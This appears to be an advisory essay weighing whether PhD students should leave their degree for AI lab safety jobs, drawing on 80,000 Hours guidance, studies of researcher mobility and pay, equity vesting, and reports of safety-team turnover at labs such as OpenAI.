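80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reduction roles try out for other roles instead. A student who has already withdrawn from a PhD is in a poor position to refuse, so they should settle the role before withdrawing.

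Some people take a stricter view, that applicants should accept safety jobs only if they are convinced the work won't make models more capable, and are prepared to quit if that changes. They oppose taking a job that advances capabilities in order to gain experience or influence. They argue that plenty of other AI jobs teach the same skills, and that few people have the same outlook after three years at a company as when they joined.

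Other critics tell people to avoid the leading labs, including their safety teams. They argue that the labs' safety work mostly makes products easier to sell or gives the companies an excuse to continue. Their standard example is training models on human ratings of their answers, which began as alignment research and helped turn chatbots into a business. 80,000 Hours agrees that this technique arguably sped up the field, but guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall. The critics add that anyone good enough for a lab to hire can probably do good research elsewhere, and that labs offer little mentoring. If they are right about mentoring, a student who leaves a good supervisor may lose more training than Wehner's argument implies.

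People sometimes join a lab hoping to influence it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes fighting Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside, including by appealing to senior management, but Google signed it anyway. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are leading a revolt that is reshaping both companies. A new hire straight from a PhD will rarely have that much influence, and 80,000 Hours advises against making influence a main reason to join.

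Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as companies draw professors and students out of universities, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. They have watched colleagues leave Stanford and the University of Texas. They also note that OpenAI's researchers use models months before the public does, which makes the jobs tempting and puts outside experts at a disadvantage.

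80,000 Hours warns that employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, may also hesitate to hire someone who has worked at a lab, especially someone who still owns a stake in it. But finishing the PhD helps with the shortage that Chandar and Frazier describe only if the graduate then works somewhere independent, rather than joining the same lab a few years later.

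## What figures on hiring, pay and doctoral study show

### Degrees and papers as proof of ability

In 2022, Ngo described OpenAI and Anthropic as very open to people without PhDs. Across the wider field, 80,000 Hours says that many technical safety research roles require a PhD, though definitely not all. Its guidance covers universities and nonprofits as well as companies, so it doesn't contradict Ngo. Even when a role doesn't require a PhD, the charity thinks it helps to have one or to be the sort of person who could get one. A student two years into a strong programme has already shown that they could, whether or not they finish.

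Most research leads have a PhD, but that alone doesn't show how much harder it is to become a lead without one. Suppose 90 of 100 leads have doctorates. If 900 of the 1,000 people who tried to become leads also had them, one in ten succeeded with or without the degree. If only 500 of the 1,000 had them, people with doctorates succeeded nine times as often. Comparing the success rates requires knowing how many people with and without doctorates tried and failed, and 80,000 Hours doesn't give those figures.

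The evidence on conference papers is better, and students can publish these well before they graduate. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used publication records and online professional profiles to track about 150,000 computer science researchers, including their moves to six large technology companies (Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM). Among people working at other companies, publishing an AI paper roughly doubled the chance of moving to one of the six the next year. People without a PhD were also more likely to make such a move if they had published AI papers. New graduates with more AI papers were more likely to start as research scientists and less likely to start as engineers, so papers seem to matter most to students who want to choose and lead research.

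People who publish a lot may be more able or more ambitious. To separate the effect of the paper from the qualities of its author, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that makes its reviewers' scores and rejected papers public. Very high or low scores usually predict whether a paper gets in, but the outcome for papers in the middle is hard to predict. The researchers studied people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 and weighted the rejected authors so that, on average, they matched the accepted ones on scores, age, education and earlier career.

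Having a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Acceptance helped male students get jobs at the large companies, while it helped female students get tenure-track university jobs instead. Before weighting, rejected papers typically scored about 4 out of 10 and accepted ones above 6, so the result depends heavily on the minority of rejected authors whose papers scored well.

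A student who has had a paper accepted before leaving therefore has some proof of ability, as Wehner did. It is unclear how far this makes up for a missing degree, because the comparison is between authors whose papers were accepted and authors whose papers were rejected, regardless of their degrees. The six companies also do not include Anthropic or OpenAI, and most of their jobs are unrelated to safety.

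### Who leaves universities

A second study, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), used US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings instead of online profiles. It linked these data to published papers to track 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI and closely related subjects than in any other field.

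Younger AI researchers leave universities more often than older ones. In 2021, 6.6% of university AI researchers under 40 moved to a job outside higher education, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. The rate for the younger group was 4.4% in 2010. About 70% of leavers remained in industry over the next five years.

Much of the 6.6% may be ordinary graduation rather than students abandoning their degrees. The study counts people as researchers once they publish a first paper, and it counts PhD students who earn wages as teaching or research assistants as university employees. If a published student with one of these jobs joins Google, the move counts as leaving academia, whether the student finished the thesis or quit after two years. Students on stipends that don't appear in employment records may not be counted at all.

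The companies these researchers joined are also a poor match for labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. After 2017, the growth in moves by younger researchers came entirely from moves to companies more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so both were too young to be among them.

The 70% figure is mildly reassuring about the chances of going back, since some of the remaining 30% presumably returned to universities. But Akcigit and colleagues don't separate people with doctorates from people without them, and returning is harder without one.

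### Where graduates go, and how easy it is to return

Finishing the degree doesn't shut people out of industry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, down from 77% in 2022. The share fell as the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145, while the number going into industry barely changed, from 280 to 288.

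That shift may already have reversed. The Computing Research Association, whose annual survey of departments is also the source of the AI Index figures, has newer figures in *Doctoral Programs*, though they cover all computing PhDs, not only those in AI. In a fixed group of American departments, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Of the 1,515 graduates from American departments whose situation was known in 2025, 11 were unemployed. The departments didn't know what had happened to another 578, so the true figure could be higher.

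Both sets of figures leave out anyone who didn't graduate, which could distort the trend. If more of the students who wanted industry jobs left early to take them, the share of graduates going into industry would fall even while companies were hiring more people.

Tenure-track jobs require a PhD, but a smaller share of computer science PhD graduates now go into them. Miserocchi and colleagues found that 26% of the computer science researchers who finished PhDs in 2005 were in tenure-track jobs three years later, compared with 15% of those who finished in 2020. The share working at the six large companies rose from 5% to 11% between the same two groups. Some of these graduates no doubt preferred industry, so the figures don't prove that professorships became harder to get.

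Confidence in academic careers has also dropped sharply in biomedicine. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed biomedical PhD students and postdocs in the United States. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier, and satisfaction with having done a PhD fell by 16 points. These answers followed changes to American science funding, so they are only a loose guide to a computer scientist's prospects. A student who wants the degree mainly to become a professor should still check hiring in their own field before turning down a lab job to finish the PhD.

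Getting back into a PhD looks harder than it did a few years ago. In the departments that CRA tracks over time, doctoral applications rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to about 35,500 in 2025, while the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025. The number of applicants may have grown more slowly than the number of applications, because one person can apply to many departments. A few years at a well-known lab would presumably strengthen an application, but a student who left an American programme in 2026 and had to reapply could not assume that a department that had admitted them once would do so again, so a written promise of readmission is more valuable than it was.

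### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares students who took a lab offer partway through a PhD with similar students who finished first. Simply comparing the later careers of those who left and those who finished would be misleading. Suppose labs make offers to the ten strongest students out of 100, and all ten accept. Those ten will probably do better than the other 90 even if leaving early didn't help their careers, or somewhat harmed them.

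A fairer study would take students who received offers at about the same stage of the PhD and compare those who joined at once with those who finished first. It would adjust for their publications and how much of the thesis was left. It would also need to follow them for perhaps ten years, because lacking the degree may only start to matter when someone looks for a second or third job. The labs are in the best position to run this study because they know who received offers and who asked to start later.

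The small size of the field would still be a problem. 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022. If every one of them had been among the 42,000 researchers in the Census study, they would have made up less than 1% of it. The field has grown since but is still small, and students who left a PhD to join it are only a small part of it. Anyone using averages for AI researchers in general is assuming that safety and governance staff have similar careers, which is a big assumption for governance staff, who may publish reports instead of conference papers.

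### What the pay difference means for a student

Universities and companies differ most clearly in pay. The table gives annual earnings in 2015 dollars, from Akcigit and colleagues. A researcher at the 90th percentile earns more than 90% of researchers in the same sector.

| US AI researchers | Universities | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Women, average for 2011–2021 | $77,000 | $113,000 |
| Men, average for 2011–2021 | $93,000 | $158,000 |
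| 90th percentile, 2021 | $185,700 | $517,300 |
| 99th percentile, 2021 | $392,000 | $1.94 million |

The pay gap at the 99th percentile grew from about $294,000 in 2001 to $1.5 million by 2021. It has attracted most of the attention, but very few people in either group earn at that level. The industry figures also leave out unused share options and any later rise in the value of people's shares, which can be a large part of what a young company pays.

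Akcigit and colleagues also compared people who moved to industry with people who moved between universities. Three years after the move, earnings had risen 63% more for those who went to industry. The comparison included only people who had worked in universities for four years before the move and stayed in the sector they moved to for the four years from the move onwards. This excludes nearly everyone who leaves two years into a PhD, as well as anyone who joined a company but soon returned to a university.

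A student who finishes the PhD and then joins a lab earns a lab salary from then on, so finishing costs them only the difference between that salary and their stipend for the remaining years of study. The gap between professors' and industry researchers' pay is therefore mostly irrelevant to them. 80,000 Hours gives $222,000 as the median pay of a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020, and thinks AI jobs often pay more. At that salary, and with a stipend of, say, $40,000, finishing costs $182,000 before tax if the student has one year left and $546,000 if they have three. If the degree then raised their pay by $50,000 a year, it would take about eleven years to make up the $546,000.

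Half a million dollars is a lot to give up. It could support a family or later fund several years of independent research. The break-even model in the previous section doesn't include pay, so a student for whom money matters would need to weigh it separately.

### Equity and staff turnover

A lab's offer usually includes equity, a stake in the company that employees receive only after working there for a set time. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months because of concerns about AI safety. He told Axios' *Scoop* that employees there must stay six months before they receive any equity, so he left with none. He said he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation.

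Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A student who comes straight from a PhD has no earlier equity to fall back on. If the job goes badly in the first few months, they may lose their unvested equity soon after giving up their university place, or feel pressure to stay in a job they have come to think is harmful. Before signing, they would benefit from finding out when the first equity vests and whether the salary alone would make the move worthwhile.

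Safety teams can also change quickly. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had researched governance at OpenAI until that April, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within the year. He described those leaving to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, as "individually giving up". By his account, the main risk was that people would stop believing in the work or lose the colleagues they had come to work with, rather than that the company would dismiss them. A student who leaves a PhD for a particular team or mentor faces the same risk. The figures are one former employee's estimate for one company in an unusually turbulent year, so they don't give a normal rate of turnover.

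Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Researchers often publish less after moving to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that five years after joining one of the six large companies, researchers publish about 57% fewer papers than if they had followed the path of those who took tenure-track jobs. This may not matter much for someone with a doctorate, but someone without one relies more on public work to show a new employer what they can do, and so has more reason to ask the lab what they will be free to publish.

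Time on such a team can be worthwhile even for someone who later leaves. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had learned useful things at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference. He didn't regret joining, but he wished he had left sooner. Some of the safety staff who stayed moved to other teams at the company, where they could work on similar projects.
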